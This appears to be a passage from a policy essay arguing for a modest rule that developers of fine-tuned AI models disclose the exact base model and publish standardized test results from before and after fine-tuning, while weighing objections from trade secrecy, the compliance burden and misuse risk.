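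Trade secrecy is a serious objection to some kinds of disclosure. A detailed list of datasets can help a competitor repeat expensive work, and if the base is public, requiring a developer to publish the exact residual would amount to requiring it to release the model. The objection is much weaker against naming the base. A competitor who learns that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 still lacks Cursor's data and training methods. Some facts about the data may be hard to keep secret anyway, because outsiders can sometimes infer its subject from the model's answers.

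The burden of compliance matters most for small developers. If each of the 447,457 fine-tunes that Wang and colleagues counted on Hugging Face required one hour of paperwork, the total would be about 250 years of full-time work, much of it for models that few people use. The EU already makes some allowance for this. *Recital 109 Proportionality of monitoring measures by the AI Office*, on ai-act-law.eu, excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, and calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. A new disclosure duty could also apply only to models with more than a certain number of users.

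Publishing too much detail about a change can help people misuse the model. For example, if a developer reported that fine-tuning weakened refusals on one kind of hacking request, attackers would know where to start. Zhong and Raghunathan showed that directions from a residual can also help attackers. Such details should go to regulators and affected customers in confidence, and the public version could follow SB 53's rule on redactions.

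Despite these objections, there is a good case for a modest duty to name the exact base model version and publish the results of a standard test before and after fine-tuning. The test would have to stay the same long enough to allow comparisons, and some prompts would have to stay private. A general duty to publish residuals is much harder to justify, particularly now that the Commission can inspect weights without releasing them.
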